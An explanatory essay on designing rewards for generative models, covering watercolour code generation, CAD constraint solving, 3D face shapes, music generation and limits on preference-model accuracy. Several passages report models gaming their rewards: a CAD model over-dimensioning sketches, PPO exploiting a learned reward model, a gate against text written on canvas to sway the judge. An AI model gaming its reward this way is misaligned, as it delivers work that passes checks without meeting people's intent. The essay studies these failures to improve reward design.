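*Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes how an engineer trained a language model to paint a peach hibiscus by writing JavaScript. The engineer followed a recipe by Surya Narreddi, whose video of similar paintings went viral in August 2026.

The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, writes code for p5.brush, a library that simulates pigment bleeding into paper. The prompt allows only 10 of the library's 47 commands, which limits the model to filled shapes. Much of the watercolour look therefore comes from the library. The main version of the reward has four parts:

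| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Style judge | 0.60 | Share of comparisons won against reference paintings |
| HPSv3 | 0.30 | Predicted human preference |
| Gate | 0.05 | Whether the code runs, puts paint on the canvas and avoids known cheats |
| Length | 0.05 | Whether the code is long enough |

The borrowed score comes from HPSv3, the image reward model. The style judge is Qwen3-VL-30B, a general vision-language model not trained on the engineer's choices. It compares each new painting with four references, in both orders, using a written description of qualities such as soft edges and translucent washes.

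The references come from a pool of 178 paintings made by other AI models. The engineer rated these paintings one at a time as "love" or "okay". Half of each draw comes from the "okay" paintings, so that a weak early model can sometimes win. The engineer's taste therefore shapes the reward through these examples, without anyone fitting a reward model to it.

### What the two scores taught

The engineer trained three versions with different weights. The table compares averages over the first and last thirds of each run. The figures come from the published descriptions of HuggingEnvs' models *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, *watercolour-grpo-hps-led* and *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*.

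| | Mostly style judge | Mostly HPSv3 | HPSv3 without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (judge, HPSv3) | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0, 0.90 |
| Training steps | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| Style judge's score | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.83 | – |
| HPSv3's score | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.71 |
| Paint coverage | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.11 → 0.14 |

HPSv3 was useful even though its score reflects many people's average taste rather than the engineer's. Training with HPSv3 alone mainly stopped the model from producing near-blank canvases and shapeless washes. Over that run, the median painting's reward rose by 0.155, while the reward of the best painting in each step rose by only 0.034. When the reward included the style judge, the good paintings improved too, and the model used more paint.

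Some of that difference may be because the version without the judge trained for 60 steps instead of 110, and its reward was rising faster than average when it stopped. The engineer also trained each version only once. Giving the judge more weight didn't lead to more wins against the pool, since the version with mostly HPSv3 finished with the higher judge score.

No outside group compared the paintings. The engineer thought the version rewarded mostly by the style judge produced the most varied and interesting ones, but that is one person's opinion. The judge's own scores are weak evidence because they were part of the reward, and nobody has checked whether it scores the same picture consistently. Taken literally, a score of 0.83 means that the new paintings usually beat a pool full of the engineer's favourites, but it could also mean that the judge's scores don't match the engineer's preferences.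 A blind comparison by the engineer would help settle this.

The gate rejects tricks such as writing text on the canvas to influence the judge, and Hugging Face doesn't report that any such trick succeeded. But the paintings fell short where the reward gave little or no incentive. The prompt asked for 15 to 30 filled shapes, and the paintings averaged between 7 and 9, because the number of shapes barely affected the reward. The paintings in each run also became more alike. The pool showed only one kind of flower, and no part of the reward encouraged variety.

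### A flat curve doesn't prove that a reward is useless

In the engineer's early attempts, the reward didn't rise. Replacing the pool and turning off the judge made no difference. Training began to work after the engineer raised the learning rate and made three other changes to the training settings.

One of those changes was to how reinforcement learning compares paintings in a group. Like Flow-GRPO, the original set-up subtracted the group's average score from each painting's score, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three paintings score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. After the division, the best and worst are 2.4 apart. If a fourth painting fails the gate and scores 0, the standard deviation grows and the same two paintings are only 0.6 apart. The engineer stopped dividing because one failure could shrink the differences between good paintings this much.

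Technical faults also affected the reward. When a painting took too long to render or a scorer didn't respond, the software at first gave the painting a zero, as if it were bad. This happened to about 1.5% of paintings overall and 5.2% in the worst run. The engineer later excluded these cases from training.

### What a fully constrained sketch is

Some design tasks have conditions that a program can check. In computer-aided design (CAD), an engineer usually starts a mechanical part by drawing a flat sketch of lines, arcs and circles. The engineer then adds constraints, such as making two lines parallel or two circles the same size, and dimensions, which set lengths, diameters and angles. When the engineer changes a dimension, a program called a constraint solver moves the geometry so that it still satisfies all the constraints and dimensions.

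A sketch is fully constrained when nothing in it can still move or change size. For example, a round hole in a plate has three degrees of freedom: horizontal position, vertical position and diameter. Two distances from the plate's edges and one diameter fix all three. Without the diameter, the sketch is under-constrained, because the hole could change size during a later edit. A second diameter would over-constrain it and would contradict the first if the numbers differed.

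In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Autodesk, a CAD software company, trained a model to add constraints and dimensions to finished drawings. The starting model, Vitruvion, had learned from 2.8 million human-made sketches, only about 8% of which were fully constrained. Because it imitated them, it fully constrained a similar share of its sketches, 8.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on only the good examples raised this to 34%.

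### The solver in place of raters

The team then used the solver in Autodesk Fusion to supply a verifiable reward. The model proposes eight sets of constraints for a drawing, and the solver usually checks each set in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A valid set earns

share of curves fully constrained + share of points fully constrained − 0.25 if unstable

An over-constrained or unsolvable sketch scores −1, and other failures score −0.5. A sketch is "unstable" if the constraints distorted it. To detect this, the software divides the drawing area into a four-by-four grid and checks whether any part moved into a different cell.

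The most successful method, RLOO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each set's reward with the average of the other seven and makes the better sets more likely. The table compares it with DPO, which trains the model on pairs ranked by solver results, and with expert iteration, which repeatedly trains the model on its own answers that pass the solver's checks. The last column shows how often the model's eight answers for a drawing differed.

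| Model | Fully constrained | Passed every check, including stability | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvion | 9% | 9% | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 33% | 47% |
| DPO | 65% | 59% | 53% |
| Expert iteration | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| RLOO | 93% | 84% | 32% |

The rise from 34% to 93% is large, but 84% is the better measure of usable sketches. The reward allows some distortion. A fully constrained but unstable sketch earns 1.75, more than the 1.60 for a stable sketch with 80% of its curves and points constrained.

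Casey and colleagues also tried training a reward model to predict the solver's results, then using PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the predicted score. The predicted score rose steadily while the actual share of fully constrained curves fell. The policy had found combinations of constraints unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the team hadn't updated the reward model while the policy trained. Using the solver's own reward removes this kind of error, but PPO failed with that reward too, because complete successes were too rare to learn from.

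### Design intent that the solver can't check

Suppose a plate has two holes of the same size. One set of constraints gives each hole its own diameter. Another gives the first hole a diameter and makes the second hole equal to it. Both sets fully constrain the sketch and earn the same reward. But if an engineer later enlarges the first hole, the second hole grows with it only if the sketch has the equality constraint.

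That may not be what the engineer wants. The holes should change together if both take the same kind of bolt, but they should probably stay independent if they have different purposes. The drawing looks the same in both cases, so neither a solver nor a person who sees only the drawing can be sure which set is right.

*AI Alignment in CAD Design* (Willis, Casey and Zhang, 2025) reports that the RLOO model learned to exploit this gap by fixing sketches in place with too many dimensions instead of a balanced mix of dimensions and constraints. The team had to add a penalty for dimensions. The stability check can't replace this penalty because it tests whether constraints distort the original drawing, not how the drawing behaves when someone edits it. The researchers had also removed symmetry constraints from the training data to simplify the task, although symmetry is one of their main examples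 of design intent.

Five professional CAD designers compared the output of five models on 30 sketches, making 1,500 choices in total. They preferred the solver-trained models to the supervised one 74% of the time, averaged across DPO, expert iteration and RLOO with the penalty. Expert iteration did best, winning 83% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which implies an average of about 70% for the other two.

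Solver success and human preference therefore favoured different methods. The 93% solver success rate came from RLOO without the penalty, while the 83% human preference figure came from expert iteration, which fully constrained only 72% of sketches. Willis and colleagues don't report solver success for RLOO with the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty reduced it. Professionals preferred the results of training with solver feedback, which is good evidence that the feedback helped, but five people and 30 sketches are too few to rank the methods firmly.

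A solver can also check constraints during generation. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026) uses the solver in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, to test each proposed constraint and reject any that would over-constrain the sketch. This prevents invalid sketches without training a policy on the solver's results, but another method is still needed to choose which valid constraints suit the part.

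Other checks need a known answer. In *ReCAD*, Li, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write code for 3D parts and rewarded it for matching a target part. The reward uses the lower of two scores, one for overlap between the shapes and one for similarity between their pictures, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. The team left vague descriptions out of reinforcement learning because several shapes could satisfy the same description. A reward based on distance from one target would penalise good alternatives.

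### One researcher's choices of 3D faces

In *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026) had no solver to check whether a face had a good shape. They used EG3D, a generator trained on ordinary photographs to produce faces viewable from different angles. It represents each face as a neural radiance field (NeRF), which assigns a colour and a density to every point in space. The pictures look realistic, but the underlying shapes often have grooves, bumps or malformed noses. In one example, a person's glasses appeared in the picture but not in the shape.

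The team first asked several people to rank shapes in groups of three, but their answers didn't settle into a stable preference. The study's primary researcher then did all the judging, looking at two to six shapes at a time. The team kept only the best and worst from each group, which gave 4,346 comparisons. They used 70% of these for training. They also added a smooth, nearly average face to each pair and assumed it was better than both.

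The reward model is a neural network that takes as input about 2.3 million density values from a block of space around the face, but not colours or finished pictures. On held-out pairs without the added face, it predicted the researcher's choice 91% of the time. Accuracy was 74% when the input was instead depth measured from three viewpoints, and 50%, no better than guessing, with depth from a single viewpoint.

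The 91% isn't comparable with ImageReward's 65.1%. One person made all the choices, so disagreement between raters couldn't lower the figure. The best and worst of up to six shapes are also usually easier to tell apart than two random ones.

Moore's team then continued EG3D's original training with the reward added. A penalty discouraged large changes in density, for the same reason as the KL penalty. The team also capped the reward, so shapes above the cap gained nothing from scoring higher. Without the cap, training on the weaker depth-based rewards pulled noses towards the camera.

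### Better shapes at some cost to the pictures

In an external study, 17 people compared 40 shapes from before and after training. They preferred the new shape in 74.4% of 680 answers and the old one in 20.7%, and had no preference in 4.9%. Moore and colleagues don't describe the participants' expertise.

One researcher's choices therefore led to results that other people liked, which is surprising given that the earlier attempt to collect rankings from a group failed. Perhaps people agreed more easily here because many of the new shapes had no obvious fault. In the earlier rankings, they may have had to choose between shapes with different faults, such as a sharp nose and a dented cheek.

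The pictures became less like real photographs, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

| Generator | FID |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.09 |
| Further training without the reward | 5.34 |
| Further training with the reward | 6.66 |

About half of the increase came from the extra training itself, which didn't visibly change the shapes, and the other half came from the reward. Variation in the depth of the faces also fell by about a third, so some of the improvement came with a loss of variety. The 17 participants judged shapes, not pictures, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the loss of image quality.

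The improved shapes appealed to new people, but the reward model didn't transfer from EG3D to other face generators. It gave low scores to well-formed heads from three of them, partly because each generator uses a different range of density values. When the team used the reward to guide one of the three, SphereHead, increasing the reward's weight raised the score from 6.69 to 8.56 but left the surfaces blistered.

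### Matching the reward to the task

A borrowed score is most useful for avoiding failures that most people would recognise, such as a blank canvas. A few dozen human comparisons can show that a score doesn't suit a task before a team spends days training on it. Moore and colleagues gave 100 pairs of old and new faces to two existing 3D reward models, both trained on many more human comparisons than their own. One scored the new version higher in 77 pairs and the other in only 39. Since people clearly preferred the new shapes, the second model would have been a poor choice for this task.

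A solver is a good way to check conditions that a design must meet regardless of taste, as long as the team doesn't treat passing as proof that the design is good. People could then choose among the designs that pass. For CAD, they might edit several fully constrained versions of a sketch and pick the one that behaves as they intended. This would be difficult with the RLOO model, which often gives identical answers, and easier with expert iteration, which solves fewer sketches but offers more alternatives. Casey and colleagues leave training with human preferences to future work.

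One person's choices are enough when that person is the customer, as with the photo sliders, or when the faults are obvious enough that others will probably agree. In the second case, that agreement needs to be tested with other people, as it was in the face study but not in the watercolour experiment. The engineer wouldn't need outside raters if the paintings were only for personal enjoyment, but would still have to compare the results blind to know whether the training had worked.

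## What the cases show about small rater pools and chosen features

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out the watercolours and the CAD sketches because nobody fitted their rewards to people's comparisons. A dash means there is no figure, often because each person judged only for themselves.

| Case | Raters | Comparisons | Agreement between raters | What the reward sees | How the team used the score | Whether people preferred the result |
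|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | – | Simulator measurements | Training a policy | Not tested; nearly matched the true reward |
| Driving style, with reasons | 10 students | 20 each | – | 7 chosen features | Planning a drive | Yes, 74% against the version without reasons |
| Exoskeleton gaits | 3 wearers | Up to 19 each | – | Gait settings | Choosing the next gait | All three ranked best, middle and worst as predicted |
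| Robot arms, separate qualities | – | 239–325 pairs per task | – | Video and the name of a quality | Training a policy | Not tested; more tasks succeeded |
| PickScore | 4,375 app users | 583,747 | – | Image and prompt | Picking from many candidates | Yes, 71% against ordinary output |
| Arena image generators | Public voters | About 5 million | – | Image and prompt | Training a generator, with other rewards | Yes, about 60% for FLUX.2 |
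| Bar charts (LQ2) | 416 crowd workers | 2,510 unanimous pairs | 64% | Chart settings | Trying every combination | Yes against defaults; level with manual layouts in the larger study |
| Network drawings | 25 people | 64,222 choices from eight | 38% | Picture of the drawing | Prediction only | Not tested |
| Photo sliders | 6 people | About 5 rounds per photo | – | Slider positions | Choosing the next grid | Users were satisfied; no rival method |
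| Colour maps | 12 scientists | 15 per map | – | 9 chosen features | Ranking and creating maps | New maps about level with the best expert map |
| Interface screens | 20 people, then 12 new ones | 12,000, then 8 each | 62% | Screenshot | Picking from 16 candidates | Yes, 60% against other methods |
| 3D faces | 1 researcher | 4,346 | – | Density values | Further training | Yes, 74% against the old shapes |

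The last column shows that a small pool of raters can be enough. Three wearers, ten students and a single researcher all supplied comparisons that led to results people liked. The column can't be used to rank the methods, because each result was compared with a different alternative. When a reward has to serve many people, the agreement column also matters, and its figures are low.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

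Suppose that a share p of designers prefers the more popular screen in a pair. Two designers agree if both choose it or both reject it, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

A model that always names the more popular screen is right with probability p. Over many pairs, the agreement rate fixes the average of (p − ½)², and the average of p − ½ can't be larger than the square root of that. This gives a limit:

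accuracy ≤ ½ + √((agreement − ½) / 2)

The designers in DesignPref, the dataset by Peng and colleagues, agreed 62.4% of the time. At that rate, a model that predicts the majority choice can match at most about 75% of individual choices (0.5 + √0.062).

As with ImageReward's raters, how often a designer matches the majority depends on how the disagreement is spread. It would be 75% if every pair split the designers 75:25, but only 62.4% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In their later paper on the same judgments, Peng and colleagues report that mild preferences matched the majority 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%. About three quarters of the preferences were mild, so the overall figure is 69.5%. This is slightly too high, since each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

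| Comparisons | Agreement | Range for a perfect majority predictor | Accuracy of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's answers | 73% | 73–84% | 69.6% |
| ImageReward's images | 65.3% | 65–78% | 65.1% |
| DesignPref's screens | 62.4% | 62–75% | 61.1% |

In all three cases, the shared model predicted a person's choice slightly less accurately than another rater's choice would have. Disagreement between raters explains much of the low accuracy, but for the screens, accuracy could still have risen by about eight points before disagreement limited it.

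The limit applies only to models that give everyone the same answer. A personal model can exceed it, but is limited by how consistently each person repeats their own choices. When participants returned to explain their choices on the most divided pairs, they kept 92.7% of those choices, though seeing their earlier answers probably raised that figure. Their written reasons are better evidence of lasting taste. Peng and colleagues scored how far each person stressed readability over visual polish, using half of the screen descriptions at a time, and the scores from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.92. For light against dark colours, the median correlation was only 0.53, based on about seven people.

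### Unanimous pairs and eight options

LQ2, the bar-chart model by Wu and colleagues, was right on 78.3% of test pairs in one experiment, even though its raters agreed about 64% of the time, which would normally limit accuracy to 76%. It exceeded that limit because the test included only pairs on which three workers had been unanimous.

If every pair had split people 76:24, three workers would all choose the favourite 44% of the time and all choose the other chart about 1% of the time. A perfect majority predictor would then be right on 97% of the unanimous pairs. If instead some pairs had a universal favourite and the rest split people evenly, the same predictor would be right on 80% of the unanimous pairs. LQ2's score should therefore be compared with a figure between 80% and 97%, but the exact figure is unknown.

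When people choose from more than two options, it is also easy to mistake the rate at which they agree for the highest accuracy a model can reach. Suppose that 50% of people prefer one drawing, 30% another and 20% a third. Two random people agree 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favourite is right 50% of the time. On average, predicting the favourite is always at least as accurate as copying a random person's choice.

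For the network drawings, Zhang and colleagues treat the 38.3% agreement between people as the target for a model. With eight options, that much agreement is compatible with a score of up to 60% for a model that always predicts the favourite. Always naming the most popular algorithm would match 43.4% of people's choices. They also found that a language model matched people as often as people matched each other if it labelled only the networks on which it was most confident, about 65% of them. That makes it a passable substitute for one randomly chosen person, which is a lower standard than predicting what most people like.

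### Too few comparisons or too few people

A reward model can be inaccurate because its raters answered too few questions, or because there were too few raters to represent everyone else. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound that separates these two shortages. It covers the gap between a model's average loss on the collected comparisons and its average loss across the whole population:

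gap ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. W measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. The number g depends on how certain the bound has to be, and is about 3.7 for 95% certainty.

Adding people shrinks every term, while adding comparisons per person shrinks only W/n. The table gives examples for a loss between 0 and 1, using made-up values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B.

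| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 12,000 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 120,000 | 0.148 |
| 40 | 300 | 12,000 | 0.084 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 0.010 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.006 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same 20 people makes no visible difference, while spreading the original number of answers over 40 people nearly halves the gap. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each person makes only one. Barreto and colleagues accept that this may be impractical. It would also make individual tastes hard to learn, since little can be inferred about a person from one answer.

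The bound applies to a model chosen in advance. A similar bound for fitted models adds a penalty for flexibility, so a model that distinguishes between people may need more data than one that doesn't. If everyone has the same taste, the added flexibility has no benefit.

Both bounds assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, and that each rater judges a newly drawn set of pairs. Design studies rarely meet either condition. DesignPref's 20 raters all judged the same pairs, so its 7,200 training labels cover only 360 pairs of screens. The extra raters added information about taste but none about other screens, which is probably one reason pooling their labels helped so little.

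When a photo editor or an exoskeleton is tuned for one person, that person is the whole population, so B is zero. Only comparisons can then be in short supply, and a few well-chosen ones can reveal much of what the person prefers. Having only one rater becomes a problem once a team offers the result to other people.

### Fitting a new person with learned features

Barreto and colleagues also propose a way to adapt a reward to someone who wasn't among the raters. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the driving studies, but a neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons instead of a person choosing them. At the same time, the software learns a separate set of weights for each rater. For a new person, the software freezes the network and fits only that person's weights, using ordinary logistic regression on their first few answers.

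This works only if each comparison is labeled with the rater who made it. Suppose that half the raters like dark screens and half dislike them. Their answers cancel out in pooled data, so training does little to make a network represent darkness, and adjusting its weights later can't recover that information. Barreto and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They took an ordinary reward model trained on pooled answers and refitted its last layer to each new user, but its predictions did not improve.

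The paper's method was right about 70% of the time after ten answers from a new user. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than guessing when given the same ten examples.

These tests used about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers and simulated the users with programs. Each program's preferences were, by design, a weighted sum of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, with positive or negative weights. Real people's preferences may not fit this form. In another test, existing reward models stood in for the users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

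Peng and colleagues tested a method closely related to this one on real judgments of interface screens. It learned shared visual factors from earlier raters, then estimated a new person's weights on those factors from eight answers. It predicted 59.8% of choices correctly, compared with 62.1% for their own method, which models a new person as a mixture of earlier raters. The difference is small but statistically significant. With only eight answers, it may be easier to work out which earlier raters someone resembles than to estimate a weight for every factor.

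If every earlier rater disliked dark screens, any mixture of those raters will also score dark screens low, whereas the weight on a learned feature can change sign to fit someone who likes them. Someone with unusual taste might therefore do better with learned features, provided they answer enough questions to set the weights.

### Asking people to explain

Conversation can also provide more information per person. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people whether a character picking apples on a shared farm was behaving respectfully. They asked another nine what a self-driving car should do when any choice would hurt someone.

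Each person judged a few varied scenes and explained their judgments. The language model GPT-3.5 then listed features the person might be relying on and suggested others to consider. After the person replied, the system asked about the scene where its prediction was least certain. The whole conversation then went into the prompt of a language model that judged new scenes. This approach fits no weights, and Blair and colleagues call it a verbal reward model.

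The table compares it with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled scenes per person. On the farm task, the accuracy figure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful scenes.

| Model | Examples per person | Farm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward, with the dialogue | 4 (farm), 6 (car) | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward, explanations only | 4 (farm), 6 (car) | 59% | 53% |
| Personal network, coded scene | 30 | 59% | 79% |
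| Shared network, coded scene | 30 | 48% | 77% |
| Personal network, image | 30 | – | 67% |
| Shared network, image | 30 | – | 77% |

The dialogue improved the verbal reward by 9 points on the farm task and 12 on the car task, although the car result is borderline with only nine people. The dialogue needs few examples but takes a lot of time. The farm conversation lasted 16 minutes on average, while people later labelled 50 scenes in under 14 minutes. On the car task, labelling 30 scenes would have taken about 7 minutes and produced a much better predictor than an 18-minute conversation did.

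People labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The verbal reward may have predicted their labels well partly because the dialogue had helped form their opinions. This makes the comparison with the version without dialogue less fair, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since people may prefer the view they reach after some thought.

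Blair and colleagues attribute the shared network's 48% on the farm to disagreement about respect. Participants did agree less about the farm than about the car, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 against 0.46. But any agreement above zero means a good predictor of the majority should beat guessing. The network also saw only 30 different scenes, however many people had labelled them, and it may have learned too little about the farm. Neither study trained an agent on the rewards, so neither shows whether people would have liked the agent's behaviour.

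### Forty hours of one person's ratings

Learning from a single rater avoids disagreement between raters but can still fail. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to improve a language model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune and chose the better of two. This took more than 40 hours and produced 7,429 recorded pairs, counting each tie twice. Branwen trained a reward model on the choices and used reinforcement learning to train the generator on the reward model's scores, repeating the cycle about 23 times.

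The generator kept collapsing into endless repetition of a note or phrase, which the reward model did not penalise. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model only changed the way it collapsed. Branwen stopped the last run before it collapsed and compared its tunes blind with those of the original model. The trained version won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is close enough to half that there may have been no difference.

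The small number of raters can't explain Branwen's weaker results, because Branwen was both the only rater and the final judge. OpenAI later had more success with the same approach on text, which could have been due to better labels or larger models. Branwen doubted that the labels were the problem, because nobody could be a better judge of Branwen's taste, and thought that a larger reward model would have learned more from the same ratings.

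It is plausible that the model was too small. Any listener notices a tune stuck on one note, so a network that misses it probably can't represent the pattern well. But a single rater can still be inconsistent, and Branwen, who made about 200 tiring ratings an hour, reports no check of how often the same pair got the same answer. The ratings are public, but nobody trained a larger model on them, so it remains unclear whether model size was the problem.

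Branwen also suspects that the choice of pairs was part of the problem. Two unrelated tunes differ in hundreds of ways, and a rater's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. OpenAI's raters had compared continuations of the same opening, which makes each choice more informative, much as twin studies need fewer people. Software had also added about 18,000 ratings, mainly to mark down broken or repetitive tunes. These made up 71% of the data and may have taught the reward model more about notation than about music.

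The 3D face experiment succeeded with fewer comparisons, also from one person. The researcher kept only the best and worst shape in each group, and many faults were obvious. The contrast suggests that what the pairs have in common, and how obvious their differences are, can matter as much as the number of pairs.

### Chosen features and pretrained networks

Blair and colleagues' car task is a rare direct test of which inputs a reward model should get, because the same people judged the same scenes. With 30 examples per person, networks given 26 coded features, such as who was at risk, were right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for networks given the picture. Pooling nine people's labels raised the accuracy of the picture-based networks to 77%, so more data made up for most of the difference.

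Those image networks were trained from scratch. A pretrained network needs fewer labels because it has already learned some features of images, but how many fewer depends on the pretraining. Zhang and colleagues froze two pretrained image models and trained only a small predictor on top. Better pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With 519 labelled networks, DINOv2's features gave 27.8% agreement with people and those of the older ResNet-50 gave 16.8%. With 10,000, the figures were 32.8% and 30.4%.

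GPT-4o mini's accuracy also depended on the pretraining. It matched 33.1% of people's choices with DINOv2's numbers but only 11.4%, no better than guessing, with ResNet's. It matched 15% to 17% with lists of the dots' coordinates and links, which a person can interpret. These scores may mostly reflect how easily each format reveals which algorithm made the drawing, since people strongly favored a few algorithms.

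Chosen features and pretrained networks both have blind spots, but the blind spots of chosen features are easier to find. Anyone can see from LQ2's list of inputs that colour is missing. A pretrained network receives the whole picture but may still not use all of it, and only a test revealed how badly HPSv3 performed on posters.

Learned features are also harder to inspect. Barreto and colleagues argue that a weighted sum should make it easier to see what each feature contributes. The weights do show this arithmetically, but knowing that feature 17 has a large weight is of little use until someone works out what feature 17 responds to. With a verbal reward model, the user can read the conversation and more easily correct a misunderstanding, though the conversation doesn't prove that the language model followed what the user said.

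A weighted sum of chosen features goes wrong outside the range of its training data in ways that a designer can foresee and forbid, such as rewarding the deletion of every label from a chart. A designer usually learns of a neural network's weaknesses when optimisation exposes them, as Branwen did with the repeated notes. Causal confusion, where the reward depends on something that merely accompanies what people like, can affect both kinds of model.

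Modest evidence suggests that personal rewards with learned features can cope with unfamiliar material. Barreto and colleagues used such rewards to choose from up to 40 answers by language models that hadn't produced the training data. As the list grew, the simulated users more often preferred the answer chosen this way to the one chosen using the shared model. This is a mild test, however, because normal language models wrote all the candidates.

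Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features to the learned ones for standards that people agree on, such as safety or factual accuracy. In a chart tool, overlapping labels could carry a fixed penalty, while the learned features adapt to each user's other preferences. The tool would then never learn from the user's answers that overlapping labels are acceptable, even if the charts they preferred had some.
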